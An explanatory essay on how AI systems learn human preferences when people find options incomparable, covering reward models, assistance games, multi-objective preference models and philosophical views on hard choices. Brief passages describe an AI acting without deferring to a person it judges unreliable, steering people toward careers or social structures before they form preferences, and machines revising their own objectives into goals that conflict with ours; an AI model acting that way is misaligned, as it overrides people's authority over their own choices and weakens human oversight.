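Many people in these experiments answered "I don't know" when they could, but people who compare pairs of options to train AI systems often don't have that choice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a common way to train language models, in which the model writes two answers to the same question and a person has to pick one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. If a person finds two answers incomparable, their forced choice still goes into the data as a preference.

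### How forced choices become one score

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. To fit it, a computer minimises a loss to find the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. Each choice adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A choice to which the model gave a probability of 90 per cent adds 0.11, and one to which it gave 10 per cent adds 2.30.

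If someone compares only A and B and picks each half the time, a model trained on those choices has the lowest loss when it gives both the same score. Any improvement to A should then put it ahead of B in the model's ranking.

With more options, the scores can be misleading in another way. No three scores can fit the choices of the person in the earlier example. If that person makes each comparison equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.73 for A+, 0 for B and −0.51 for A.

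| Choice | How often the person makes it | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 38% |
| A+ over A | 90% | 78% |
| A+ over B | 55% | 67% |

The model now ranks B above A, although the person chose them equally often when offered both. B gets the higher score because the person chose it nearly as often as A+ when offered those two, but usually chose A+ over A. The model also understates how sure the person is that A+ is better than A. It treats whatever the scores can't explain as random error.

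### When indecision looks like irrationality

Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone who has to choose between incomparable options may choose at random, and so may reverse their choice later. A machine that assumes a single utility function will treat these reversals as a sign of limited rationality.

This matters in an assistance game because how far a machine should defer to a person depends on how reliable the person is. In the version that Benavoli and colleagues study, a machine can make a change that might benefit someone, do nothing, or let that person decide. They prove that letting the person decide is always best if the person is rational and the machine is unsure what they want, and never best if the person makes mistakes and the machine is certain what they want. In 1,000 simulated games, a machine that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utilities never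 deferred.

When the person makes mistakes and the machine is also uncertain, whether the machine should ask before acting depends on the probabilities and values involved. Suppose the present situation is worth 5 to the person, and a change is equally likely to make it worth 9 or 3. Making the change without asking has an expected value of 6.

| How often the person picks the better option | Expected value of letting them decide |
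|---|---|
| 100% | 7.0 |
| 80% | 6.4 |
| 67% | 6.0 |
| 50% | 5.5 |

A machine that estimates the person is right less than two-thirds of the time will therefore act without asking. It could easily underestimate the person's reliability if it learned from forced choices between options they could not compare, because they made those choices at random. They may still be very reliable when they do have a preference. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the machine should not assume that preferences are complete.

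### What models with ties add

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi et al., 2026) reviews two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that allow ties. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold below which a judge cannot notice a difference. In 1970, Roger Davidson proposed a model in which a tie is most likely when two options have the same score. Developers have since used both to train language models. Including tied answers worsens performance with the standard training method but not with these two models.

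These models still give each option only one score. In Davidson's model, if A and B have the same score, the person must choose A+ over B exactly as often as A+ over A. The model therefore can't reproduce the small-improvement pattern in that case.

A threshold model can reproduce this pattern by placing B between A and A+. Suppose A scores 0, B 0.6 and A+ 1.2, and the person notices only differences greater than 1. They prefer A+ to A but can't separate B from either. The coffee drinker who can't taste 50 grains of sugar is in the same position.

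A second improvement shows the difference. Let B+ be B with slightly more security. Someone torn between liberty and security may prefer A+ to A and B+ to B, but be unable to rank A+ against B or B+ against A. No threshold model allows this. If A+ is more than 1 point above A, and B+ is more than 1 point above B, then the combined score of A+ and B+ is more than 2 points above that of A and B. So either A+ is more than 1 point above B, or B+ is more than 1 point above A, and the model predicts a preference the person does not have.

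Benavoli and colleagues draw the same distinction. A person has limited discernment if they can't notice a small difference on one scale, but two options are truly incomparable for them if they have several utility functions that disagree about which is better. A tie button records both cases the same way.

### What happens when undecided people have to choose

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) simulate people whose indecision comes from conflicting priorities, such as saving the most lives and protecting their family. Each priority has a weight. The person adds up the evidence for each option separately and compares the two totals, rather than combining everything into one score.

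Suppose liberty and security have equal weights, A scores 0.8 for liberty and 0.3 for security, and B scores 0.3 and 0.8. A leads by 0.5 on liberty, which gives it 0.25 in weighted evidence, and B gets the same amount from security. In Flanigan and Si's model, a person is in conflict when there is plenty of evidence but neither option has a large enough lead. At the settings they use in this test, a large enough lead means having at least five-thirds as much evidence as the other option. If A's liberty score rises to 0.85, the evidence is 0.275 for A and 0.25 for B, so the person is still in conflict.

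The model classifies a person as indifferent when there is little evidence for either option, which is a looser condition than exact equality. Between A+ and A there is only 0.025 of evidence, all of it for A+, so the model classifies the person as indifferent even though A+ is better in one way and worse in none.

Flanigan and Si prove that the Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which people are never in conflict or indifferent and can settle each question without considering any other. They then test what happens when a learner assumes the Bradley–Terry model but people are sometimes undecided. Each simulated person has five priorities and chooses between candidates described by five features. The learner selects its own questions and estimates the weights. The table shows average results over 40 random sets of weights.

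| What undecided people do when they have to choose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority that favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is a share of the difference in value between the best and worst candidates in a typical decision. The worst-case loss is the loss in the decision where the learned weights do the most harm, as a share of the largest difference in value that any decision could involve.

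The learned weights were wrong by 14 to 24 per cent of the maximum possible error. When people followed their top priority, the learner gave that priority too much weight in 38 of 40 runs. When they favoured candidates like themselves, the learner treated this bias as part of what they valued in 35 of 40 runs. Coin tosses did not push the weights in either of these directions.

The average loss is small because slightly wrong weights usually still lead to the best candidate, or one nearly as good. This is reassuring for routine decisions but not for rare ones between candidates with very unusual features.

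These losses are hard to interpret when a person's preferences are incomplete. Flanigan and Si measure them against a weighted sum of the five priorities, but explicitly avoid claiming that the sum represents what the person prefers. If the person can't rank two candidates, there may be no fact about which choice was the mistake. The errors in the weights are easier to interpret, because they show how people's habits for getting through a difficult question can be recorded as their values.

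### Questions that leave out the rest of the future

Another problem arises when people care about how several decisions fit together. Flanigan and Si give an example in which two people, one of them your relative, could each receive one of two identical goods. You care a great deal that both get something, and slightly about helping your family.

A learner asks whether your relative or another person should get the first of two goods, without saying who will get the second. The fair choice is whoever won't get the second good. You don't know who that is, so fairness gives you no reason to pick either, and you choose your relative because they are family. You give the same answer about the second good. The learner concludes that you want your relative to have both, which is the least fair outcome.

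Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority is perfectly balanced in this way, no number of these comparisons can reveal its weight. This is a serious difficulty for Russell's definition, because a person's preferences between whole futures may depend on how the parts combine, while most of the choices a machine can observe concern one part at a time. Even if the person in this example had a total ranking of the four possible outcomes, the learner would still get it wrong.

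### Learning from "I can't decide"

If people could report indecision, they would not have to invent a preference. Flanigan and Si looked for signs that people could do this in 20 interviews about who should receive a kidney, and found hesitation, self-correction or other marks of indecision in 18. One person had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would live 10 more years and a patient who had no dependents and would live 20, and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

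In the simulations, reports of indecision also helped the learner find the weights faster. The table gives results for people who are undecided fairly often. The maximum possible error in the weights is 2.

| What the learner does | Error in the weights after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Uses reports of indecision | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Forces a choice, and people answer exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes | 0.16 | 1.2% |
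| Discards questions that people can't answer | 0.34 | 1.8% |

According to Drago and colleagues, systems that learn from comparisons usually throw incomparable pairs away as errors, as in the last row of the table. This wastes the questions asked about those pairs and biases the data toward pairs people found easy to compare.

An AI can learn more when people are allowed to say they are undecided than when they are forced to choose, even if they answer without random error. Suppose people weigh liberty against one other priority, with weights that sum to 1, and each of two options is better on one priority by the same amount. A forced choice shows only whether liberty's weight is above or below 0.5. Now suppose people can also say "I can't decide", and they choose only when one priority's weight is at least five-thirds of the other's. Choosing the freer option then puts liberty's weight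 at 0.625 or more, while "I can't decide" puts it between 0.375 and 0.625. Each answer leaves a narrower range than a forced choice would.

A learner found the weights almost as quickly when people had a single "I can't decide" option as when they had separate options for conflict and indifference. This comparison covers only speed, so it gives no reason to think that conflict and indifference are the same.

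The simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from random errors, but real people might say they can't decide because they don't want to think. Flanigan and Si also warn that the advantage may be smaller when a learner can't choose its own questions. When indecision was extremely common, the forced choices did better, but only because the simulation assumed that people could still choose in the orderly way the Bradley–Terry model describes.

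### Four answers and several scores

Drago and colleagues go further and build incomparability into the learning model. A person watches two records of what a machine did, such as two car journeys, and says that they prefer the first, prefer the second, are indifferent, or find the two incomparable. Each record has a utility vector, a list of numbers, one for each objective, such as speed or safety. The probability of each answer depends on the differences between the two lists.

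They require three things of an adequate model:

- If one option is far better on every objective, the likeliest answer is that the person prefers it.
- If the options are equal on every objective, the likeliest answer is "indifferent".
- If each option is far better on some objective, the likeliest answer is "incomparable".

Drago and colleagues prove that no model can meet all three of these modest requirements and also have a loss that is convex in the utility differences for every answer. Models with a convex loss are the easiest for a computer to fit, because the loss is shaped like a bowl and moving downhill always leads to the lowest point.

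Imagine a row of comparisons in which the first option's lead in speed always equals the second option's lead in safety. The options are equal in the middle of the row, and the conflict grows towards both ends, with the two options swapping roles at the centre. If the loss were convex for every answer, the following would be true:

1. "Incomparable" is the likeliest of the four answers at both ends, so its probability there is above a quarter and its loss approaches a finite value. A convex curve that starts to rise keeps rising at least as steeply, so one that levels off at both ends must be flat all along. The probability of "incomparable" is therefore the same everywhere in the row.
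2. "Indifferent" is likelier than "incomparable" in the middle but less likely at the ends. Its loss therefore rises towards each end and, being convex, never stops rising. The probability of "indifferent" falls to zero.
3. The two preferences share whatever probability is left at the ends. "Incomparable" has less than half, because "indifferent" beats it in the middle, so more than half is left. Neither preference can be as likely as "incomparable", so each must have some of the remainder. Their losses also approach finite values at both ends, which makes them flat too.
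4. If three of the four probabilities never change, neither does the fourth. "Indifferent" must then have zero probability in the middle, where it is supposed to be the likeliest answer.

In practice, a computer may stop at a low point that is not the lowest. Drago and colleagues show that more data shrinks only part of their upper limit on the resulting error. The rest grows with the share of incomparable pairs. They offer a method that finds the lowest point for two objectives, but finding it for three remains an open problem.

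### Working through the model

Drago and colleagues propose a model that gives each of the four answers a score. With two objectives, let d₁ and d₂ be the first option's lead on each, which is negative when that option is behind.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Prefers the first | (d₁ + d₂)/2 |
| Prefers the second | −(d₁ + d₂)/2 |
| Indifferent | α |
| Incomparable | γ × \|d₁ − d₂\|/√2 + β |

The numbers α and β represent how readily the person says "indifferent" and "incomparable", and γ represents how sensitive they are to conflict. We convert the scores to probabilities with softmax, raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If we remove the "incomparable" answer and use one objective, we get Davidson's model of ties. If we remove "indifferent" as well, we get the Bradley–Terry model.

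Let α be 1, β be 0 and γ be 1. If the first option leads by 3 on speed and trails by 3 on safety, the four scores are 0, 0, 1 and 4.24. Raising e to these powers gives 1, 1, 2.7 and 69.6, so "incomparable" has a probability of 69.6/74.3, or 0.94.

| Leads on speed and safety | Prefers the first | Prefers the second | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
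| 3 and 3 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 3 and 0 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.53 |

The first three rows are sensible, but in the last row "incomparable" is the most likely answer even though the first option is faster and just as safe. This happens because the model measures conflict by the difference between the first option's leads, which are 3 on speed and 0 on safety. Drago and colleagues show that with two objectives, keeping γ below about 0.71 prevents this. If γ is 0.5, "prefers the first" rises to 0.43 in the last row and "incomparable" drops to 0.28. In the first row, where the objectives do conflict, "incomparable" drops to 0.64.

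The value of γ also determines whether a large gain can outweigh a loss. Suppose the first option is behind by 3 on safety and γ is 0.5. Once that option leads by more than 17.5 on speed, the person is more likely to prefer it than to call the pair incomparable. If γ is 1, no lead on speed is large enough to have this effect.

We can try the small-improvement test on this model with γ at 0.5. Improving the first journey's speed by 0.3 raises the probability of "incomparable" from 0.64 to 0.66, so the improvement doesn't settle the comparison. But if the person compares the improved journey with the original, the most likely answer is "indifferent", with probability 0.46, while the probability of preferring the improved one is only 0.20. As in Flanigan and Si's model, a small enough improvement looks like a tie. A machine could still detect the improvement from the utility vectors it has learned,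 since the faster journey has a higher number for speed and the same number for safety.

### How many objectives, and which ones?

The machine needs the number of objectives before it starts. That may be reasonable for a car's speed and safety, but the number is much harder to give for whole futures, because people may not be able to list everything they care about. Drago and colleagues note that even with a complete record of which options a person ranks, finding the smallest number of objectives that explains it can be computationally intractable. With more than three objectives, no value of γ guarantees both the three requirements and the sensible result when one option is at least as good as another in every way.

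The machine also can't fully recover the objectives from the answers, though it can recover the sum of their utilities. With two objectives, it can recover both except for which objective is which and how strongly they conflict. For instance, leads of 3 and −3 with γ at 0.5 give the same answers as leads of 1.5 and −1.5 with γ at 1, so the machine can't distinguish a severe conflict that barely troubles the person from a milder one that troubles them more. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well.

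In a method described by Benavoli and colleagues, people select every option they would accept, as in Eliaz and Ok's test, so they don't need a separate "incomparable" answer. In a simulated example, one option has utilities of 9.5 and 3.1, another has 9.1 and 8.9, and a third has 7.3 and 1.8. Offered the first two, the person accepts both, because each is better on one utility, but they reject the third when the first is available. From 100 such choices, a learner recovered both utility functions, apart from changes of scale that would not affect any choice. The example assumes two utility functions from the start and ignores exact ties, so accepting both options always means that the two utilities rank them differently.

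### Wang's Identification Problem

These methods are recent. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that today's AI agents can't recognise incomparability at all, because developers design them to find the best option. He calls this inability the Identification Problem.

Engineers often combine the objectives in a weighted sum. The planning software in a self-driving car, for example, scores each possible path for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then takes the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights by trying them in test scenarios. Like any single utility function, the total cannot represent two paths as incomparable.

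Another approach is to list the Pareto front, which contains every option that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Wang describes a study of how to share donated livers. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies, discarded those that were worse than another policy on every objective, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. This avoids imposing weights on the objectives, but people may still be able to compare the options on the front. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on a Pareto front if having cake is one of the objectives, and nobody finds that choice hard. Someone may also be indifferent between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges. Both bundles are on the front whether the person is indifferent between them or can't compare them.

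A machine's own uncertainty is no better as a guide to incomparability. Researchers measure it with policy entropy, which is highest when the machine gives every option the same probability. Equal probabilities could mean that the options are incomparable, that they are equally good, or that the machine doesn't know which is better. Wang imagines experts who are certain, and all agree, that no exact weighting of efficiency and fairness is correct. Some options are incomparable for these experts even though they aren't uncertain about anything.

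A language model can write that a choice is difficult, and developers could train one to predict which pairs of options people find incomparable. Wang accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts that it would work. Choice data rarely show whether people find two options incomparable or are indifferent between them, and he thinks most people could not label incomparability reliably without training in the concept. Experts could, but they would not represent everyone else.

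Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment gives some reason for more optimism. Participants almost never said "I don't know" when they compared a gamble with itself, so ordinary people can evidently tell a gap in their preferences from an exact tie in simple cases. It is less clear that they can tell whether a gap comes from their values or from missing information.

Wang also thinks that predicting a label is very different from weighing the options and finding them incomparable. That may be true, but a machine that serves someone else's preferences only has to detect when that person can't compare the options. Drago and colleagues' model is designed to predict this, and a computer fits it by optimisation. The obstacle therefore seems to be the use of a single score more than optimisation itself.

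### An ensemble that must agree

Wang proposes a way to represent incomparability with ordinary reward models. He starts from Hájek and Rabinowicz's comparison of a person's permissible rankings to the members of a jury. The machine uses an ensemble of reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently. If every model scores the same option highest, the machine treats that option as preferred. If every model scores the options equally, it treats the person as indifferent. If the models rank the options differently, it treats the options as incomparable. This is a practical version of the multi-utility representation.

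We can test the idea on the futures from the earlier example. A scores 8 for liberty and 3 for security, B scores 3 and 8, and A+ scores 8.5 and 3. The ensemble's three models give liberty weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

| Pair | Model with 0.3 | Model with 0.5 | Model with 0.7 | If all must agree | If we average the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | tie | A | incomparable | tie |
| A+ and A | A+ | A+ | A+ | prefers A+ | prefers A+ |
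| A+ and B | B | A+ | A+ | incomparable | prefers A+ |

The ensemble passes the small-improvement test when its three models have to agree. Averaging the models fails the test because the average is itself a single score. An assistance game that gives each model a probability of one-third and maximises expected utility would give the same result as averaging.

The result also depends on how far apart the models' weights are. If the weights were 0.49, 0.5 and 0.51, the models would still disagree about A and B, but all three would rank A+ above B. The ensemble would then classify A and B as incomparable, even though a slight improvement to A is enough to rank it above B, as in a near-tie. Wang says the weights should cover the range of permissible trade-offs, but he does not explain how to find that range and has not tested the proposal. He expects an ensemble to be slower and more expensive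 than one model.

Training several models on the same forced choices would not supply the range. The models' predictions would differ mainly where data was scarce, so the differences would measure uncertainty from limited data. With more data, the predictions would tend to converge, even if the person still could not compare the options.

The range could instead come from people's reports of what they can't compare. If someone can't rank A+ against B, their range must include weights on liberty below 0.476. If they rank a version of A that scores 10 and 5 above B, their range includes no weights below 0.3. The bottom of the range is therefore between these two numbers, and asking them to compare B with a version of A that scores 9 and 4 would show whether the bottom is below 0.4. The machine can be uncertain about where the range begins and ends, just as it can be uncertain about a single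 weight. More answers would reduce that uncertainty without shrinking the range itself to a single weight.

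## What is lost if a machine fills in the gaps?

A machine that has learned which weights a person accepts could pick one of them and use it for every choice. It would then have a total ranking of futures, even though the person does not. This would make the machine much simpler, and there is a good argument that it would do the person no harm.

### The argument that filling gaps is harmless

Suppose again that a person accepts any weight on liberty from 0.3 to 0.7, and that a machine choosing for them always uses 0.55. The person might have chosen differently, but because the machine follows a completion of their preferences, it never picks an option they think is worse than another available one.

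The machine is also safe from money pumps, because it uses the same weight for every choice. And it never has to stop and ask, which is useful when there is no time.

The machine's weight does have to fall inside the person's range. At every weight in that range, the person prefers a future that scores 5.5 for liberty and 10 for security over A, but a machine with a weight of 0.75, which is outside the range, would choose A. So anyone who wants to fill in the gaps safely must first find out roughly where the gaps are.

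In a passage of *Human Compatible* that Gardels reprints, Russell argues that machines could settle most moral dilemmas the wrong way without causing a catastrophe, because a dilemma has good arguments on both sides. He says that whether humanity should survive is not such a dilemma. Similarly, if a person thinks extinction is worse than a good future at every weight they accept, every way of filling the gaps in their ranking will place extinction lower.

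This is a strong reply to the fear that ignoring incomparability would lead to disaster. But it assumes that futures a person can't rank are fairly close in value, and some may be much further apart. On Thornley's account of neutrality, for example, some ways of completing the ranking would have a machine choose an awful population over a wonderful one with enough neutral lives added.

### Which completion?

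Different completions of a person's preferences can lead the machine to choose very different futures. With a weight of 0.55 on liberty the machine chooses A, and with a weight of 0.45 it chooses B, where the state watches people more closely. The person's preferences don't favour either weight, so the reason for choosing one has to come from somewhere else, most likely from whoever built the machine.

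This matters more when one machine advises many people. In the earlier example, law beats philosophy if pay counts for more than half of the total. If a million people who can't rank the two careers choose for themselves, some will enter each, but if they all follow an assistant that gives pay a weight of 51 per cent, they will all become lawyers. None of them will have a career they think is worse than the alternative, but the assistant's designers will have decided how many of them become philosophers.

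Burone and Decancq show how much can depend on such a choice when a government wants to know who is worst off. In their Dutch survey, an undecided person's well-being is a range of incomes, and a complete ranking of people has to reduce each range to one number. They prove that under four conditions this number must be a weighted average of the two ends of the range, and that the conditions do not settle the weight. (One condition already assumes that a gain at one end offsets a loss at the other at a fixed rate, so the proof mainly brings the value judgment into the open.)

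Suppose one person's well-being is a range from €1,000 to €2,000 and another's is exactly €1,400. The first person counts as worse off if the upper end of the range gets less than 40 per cent of the weight, and the second counts as worse off if it gets more. The table shows who was in the worst-off tenth of the Dutch respondents under three different weights.

| The worst-off tenth | Lower end only | Midpoint | Upper end only |
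|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "Don't know" at least once | 65% | 32% | 20% |
| Average monthly income | €1,606 | €1,111 | €1,075 |

Using the lower end gives priority to anyone who might be badly off, but it mostly picks out people with wide ranges, whose average income is not far below the €1,798 average for everyone surveyed. Using the upper end picks out poorer people but could miss someone who is undecided and badly off. The choice also changes measured inequality by up to five points on the 0–100 Gini scale. The midpoint is a compromise, and Burone and Decancq deny that it or any other weight is neutral.

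The results also give some support to the other side. About 88 per cent of pairs of people come out in the same order at every weight. The choice of weight affects only the remaining pairs, but that is enough to replace more than half of the worst-off group.

### More precise than the person

Even if Gustafsson is right that rational people would have total rankings, a machine that supplies one may be doing more than correcting a mistake. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma 2026) responds to a similar argument in economics. When people choose inconsistently, many behavioural economists try to work out the consistent preferences those people would have if they were rational, then judge policies by those preferences. This is called preference purification. Thoma grants that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences, but argues that this doesn't single out one set they ought to have,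 and that until a person settles on one, there may be no precise fact about what is best for them.

She gives the example of someone choosing between three flats.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | small | medium | close |
| D | medium | short | far |
| E | large | long | medium distance |

A renter who prefers whichever flat is better in more respects will prefer D to C, E to D, and C to E. Making these preferences consistent requires overruling at least one of them, and the renter's wishes may not determine which.

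Thoma describes two harms of assigning people preferences they don't have. First, the economist may correct choices that don't need correcting. Someone who keeps changing their mind between two flats, without losing anything by it, isn't acting against their own interests, but an economist who has assigned them a preference may try to make them stick to it. Second, the economist's values can be mistaken for the person's. Writers on nudging tend to assume that shoppers really prefer the healthier snack, and some methods for correcting risky choices in effect make people neutral about risk. These may be good values to promote, but an economist who promotes them is no longer just deferring to what people want.

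An assistant that scores one flat at 81 and another at 79 could mislead a renter in the same way. The order may depend on a weight she never chose, even though the scores look like a measurement of her preferences.

Thoma prefers two alternatives to purification. The first is a framework by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which ranks two options only if people choose consistently between them in different contexts, excluding choices that are clear mistakes. It justifies fewer interventions than purification does, but economists can still use it to give advice on some questions, such as the default settings of pension plans. The second is to fill the gaps with other values, provided economists do so openly and under democratic control.

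### Losing the chance to decide

Chang thinks that a machine that fills in the gaps also takes away a person's chance to create their own reasons. In *Hard Choices*, she argues that the hardest choices are hard because the options are on a par. The reasons the world provides don't settle such a choice, but a person can create a new one by committing to an option. Someone who commits to philosophy then has more reason to be a philosopher than a lawyer, although neither career was better before.

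People can also drift, which means choosing an option without committing to it. In *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng reports an example from a talk Chang gave in 2025. If you commit to Harry, you make him the best person for you to spend your life with, but if you drift into a relationship with him, he remains on a par with Tom and Dick. Chang holds that what people do in hard choices shapes the values they have afterwards. A machine might predict correctly that you would commit to Harry, but it can't make the commitment for you. If it acts on the prediction, it will treat you as having a reason you have not yet created, and its values and yours will diverge.

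In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interviewer raises an objection much like Russell's, that a machine which ignores parity will make bad decisions only in hard cases. Chang answers by comparing the machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of these choices need be bad, and if the options were on a par, the child could rationally have made them. But a child who always goes along with the parents' choices becomes the person the parents wanted, and gives up some of the power to decide for themselves.

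The comparison is persuasive for careers and marriages, and it doesn't depend entirely on parity. Someone who agrees with Raz that the options are strictly incomparable, or with Broome that it is vague which is better, could still want to decide for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues share the worry without relying on commitments. They warn that AI systems could steer people into particular careers, or societies into particular structures, before anyone has formed a preference about them. A person steered into law may come to prefer it, which would seem to show that the machine chose well, but the same person might have come to prefer philosophy if steered there.

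In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that engineers design machines to recognise hard choices and bring a person into the decision. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a project she now leads to develop this idea. She also argues that a machine may toss a coin if it is uncertain which option is better, if the options are strictly incomparable, or if a vague word leaves the matter open, but that parity itself never makes this acceptable. The dispute over what explains the small-improvement pattern therefore matters in practice, because on Chang's view a machine should treat parity differently from every rival explanation.

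### Wang's objections

Wang agrees with Chang that people can settle hard choices by deliberating, but thinks she applies the idea to AI badly. People have long let ordinary software make choices for them without minding that it can't recognise incomparability, and Chang doesn't explain why AI should meet a higher standard. Wang's own explanation is that AI systems do more kinds of work with less supervision, so the same weakness matters more.

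He also points out that waiting for a person can defeat the purpose of a machine. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to its driver would be useless and dangerous. Some hard choices are also unimportant. Someone who can't rank a holiday in Lisbon against one in Barcelona can reasonably toss a coin, though Wang expects Chang to object even to that.

Chang can partly answer this. Her rule against coin tosses concerns only how the options compare, and she recognises that other considerations, such as saving time, might affect how to choose. She could therefore accept a coin toss in an emergency, and perhaps when choosing a holiday, if the choice isn't worth an evening's thought.

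Wang also objects that Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons, while no existing AI responds to reasons at all. This seems less serious for an assistant, which only has to detect that the person it works for finds a choice hard, not experience it as hard itself.

### Could a machine settle the choice itself?

Even a machine that could recognise incomparability, perhaps with an ensemble of reward models, would face what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. Wang defines resolving a hard choice as forming a preference by deliberating when you had none before. If Sartre's student thinks it over and decides to fight, he changes what he cares about and becomes a somewhat different person. If he goes to England to fight because of a coin toss, he hasn't resolved the choice. A machine can toss a coin or apply a fixed weight, but Wang argues that no known technology lets it revise its objectives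 as people do. Some systems can modify their own reward models, but only under learning rules that people wrote to serve their own purposes.

Wang doesn't decide whether engineers should try to build machines that can revise their own objectives. Such a machine might adopt goals that conflict with ours, and its decisions would be harder to explain. People may also want to make some trade-offs between values themselves. But there may be choices where no person is available and a random pick seems wrong. Picking at random also weakens the link between a machine's internal states and what it does. So if we ever want to hold machines accountable for hard choices, they may need to resolve those choices instead of randomising, though Wang notes that most philosophers doubt we should hold them accountable.

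In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, however, Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome such a gap in responsibility. For example, a hospital might prefer that no doctor has to take the blame for choosing which of two patients gets the only bed.

Resolution would not solve the problem for an assistant. If the machine changes its own objectives until it ranks law above philosophy, the person still has no preference between the two. The machine has only filled in the gap by a more elaborate method, using a weight that neither the person nor the engineers chose.

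### What an assistant can do instead

An assistant that leaves the gap open still has to do something. It has at least six options, and it can combine them.

| What the assistant does | When it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the person | There is time and they care about the choice | Their attention, and they may have no answer |
| Shows the conflict | They want to decide but can't see what is at stake | Effort, and the presentation may steer them |
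| Keeps both options open | Waiting is cheap and something may change | Fees, and options may expire |
| Keeps the status quo | The present is acceptable and can continue | Missed gains, and results that depend on where people started |
| Picks at random | Little is at stake, or nobody can decide in time | No one has decided, and repeated picks can conflict |
| Follows the norms of its role | People agree on what the role requires | The norms may conflict too |

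Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the last of these. They think a single score is fine for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value off against another, but that a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. Wang objects that such norms can lead to incomparable options. A doctor, for example, may owe a patient both candour and kindness. But some norms settle who should decide, even if they don't settle which option is better. A doctor who can't rank two treatments for a patient can explain both and let the patient choose.

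### A choice with time to spare

Suppose an assistant is helping a renter who has a week to choose a flat. She would give up somewhere between 0.5 and 2 square metres of space to shorten her commute by a minute.

| Flat | Size | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 45 m² | 20 minutes |
| Suburban | 75 m² | 50 minutes |
| Halfway | 50 m² | 45 minutes |

The assistant can reject the halfway flat without asking her. It is 5 square metres larger than the central flat, but the extra 25 minutes are worth at least 12.5 square metres to her. It is also worse than the suburban flat, which is 25 square metres larger and adds only 5 minutes. The central and suburban flats are incomparable, because the suburban flat is 30 square metres larger, and the 30 minutes she would save by living in the centre are worth anywhere from 15 to 60 square metres to her.

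The assistant should then ask her, but common methods for deciding when to ask don't handle this case well. One method in *PACT* (2026), on robots that help people with tasks, weighs the harm of an interruption against the harm of a wrong action. If a mistake is ten times as bad as an interruption, the robot asks whenever it estimates more than a 10 per cent chance that it should. In training, the robot is penalised for not asking only if acting alone would have led to an error. Choosing either flat for the renter would not be an error by her own preferences, so a robot trained this way would learn not to ask. It should ask even when neither option would be an error, because the choice is hers to make.

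Asking for a preference also won't help if there is none to report. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests whether language models request missing information before they act. In one task, a resident's comparison of two apartments is missing, and the model has to ask for it before it can finish. Asking is right if the resident has a preference that nobody has recorded, but our renter might answer that she can't rank the two flats.

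The assistant can then show her the conflict. It might tell her that the central flat would save her an hour a day and the suburban one would give her a spare room, and suggest that she try the longer commute. This could reveal a preference she didn't know about, or help her commit to one of the flats.

It could also pay €200 to hold both flats for the week, but that is worthwhile only if she might learn something or make up her mind in that time. Otherwise, she will end up with a flat she could have had on the first day, and €200 less.

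If she still doesn't want to decide, the assistant could toss a coin, but it should toss only once. Suppose it tosses again every time the lease ends, and each move costs €1,000. Over ten years there are nine renewals, so on average she will move 4.5 times and pay €4,500. No single toss gives her a flat she thinks is worse, but if the order doesn't matter to her, she could have spent the same number of years in each flat with a single move. Thoma makes the same point about a renter who pays an agent a fee for every change of mind.

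A machine that filled in the gap with a fixed weight would avoid this loss, since it would choose the same flat every year. An assistant that remembered the result of its first toss and kept to it would also avoid the loss, without needing a ranking of anything else.

### A choice with two seconds to make it

Suppose a self-driving car is catching up with a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The self-driving car can pass close to the cyclist, which puts the cyclist at more risk, or move out closer to the oncoming car, which puts the people in both cars at more risk. The car's owner can't rank these options, and the car has two seconds to choose.

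The car has no time to ask its owner or explain the conflict. Staying in the lane at the same speed doesn't help either, because the car would pass close to the cyclist. It could pick one of the two paths at random, but only if it picked once and kept to that path. If it chose again ten times a second, the chance that all 20 picks in two seconds would agree is about one in 524,288. It would almost certainly swerve between the paths, which is more dangerous than following either one.

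If there is room, the car can slow down and stay behind the cyclist, as a careful driver would. This keeps both paths open but causes a short delay. If there is no room, the car needs a rule that gives an immediate answer, and a fixed set of weights is a reasonable one.

So a machine is sometimes right to fill in the gap, but someone still has to choose the weights. Wang notes that nobody claims the weights engineers use today represent a defensible judgment about who should bear the risk. The two-second limit applies only to the car, so regulators, cyclists and drivers could debate the weights for months before it goes on the road, and change them later if they turn out to favour one group too much.
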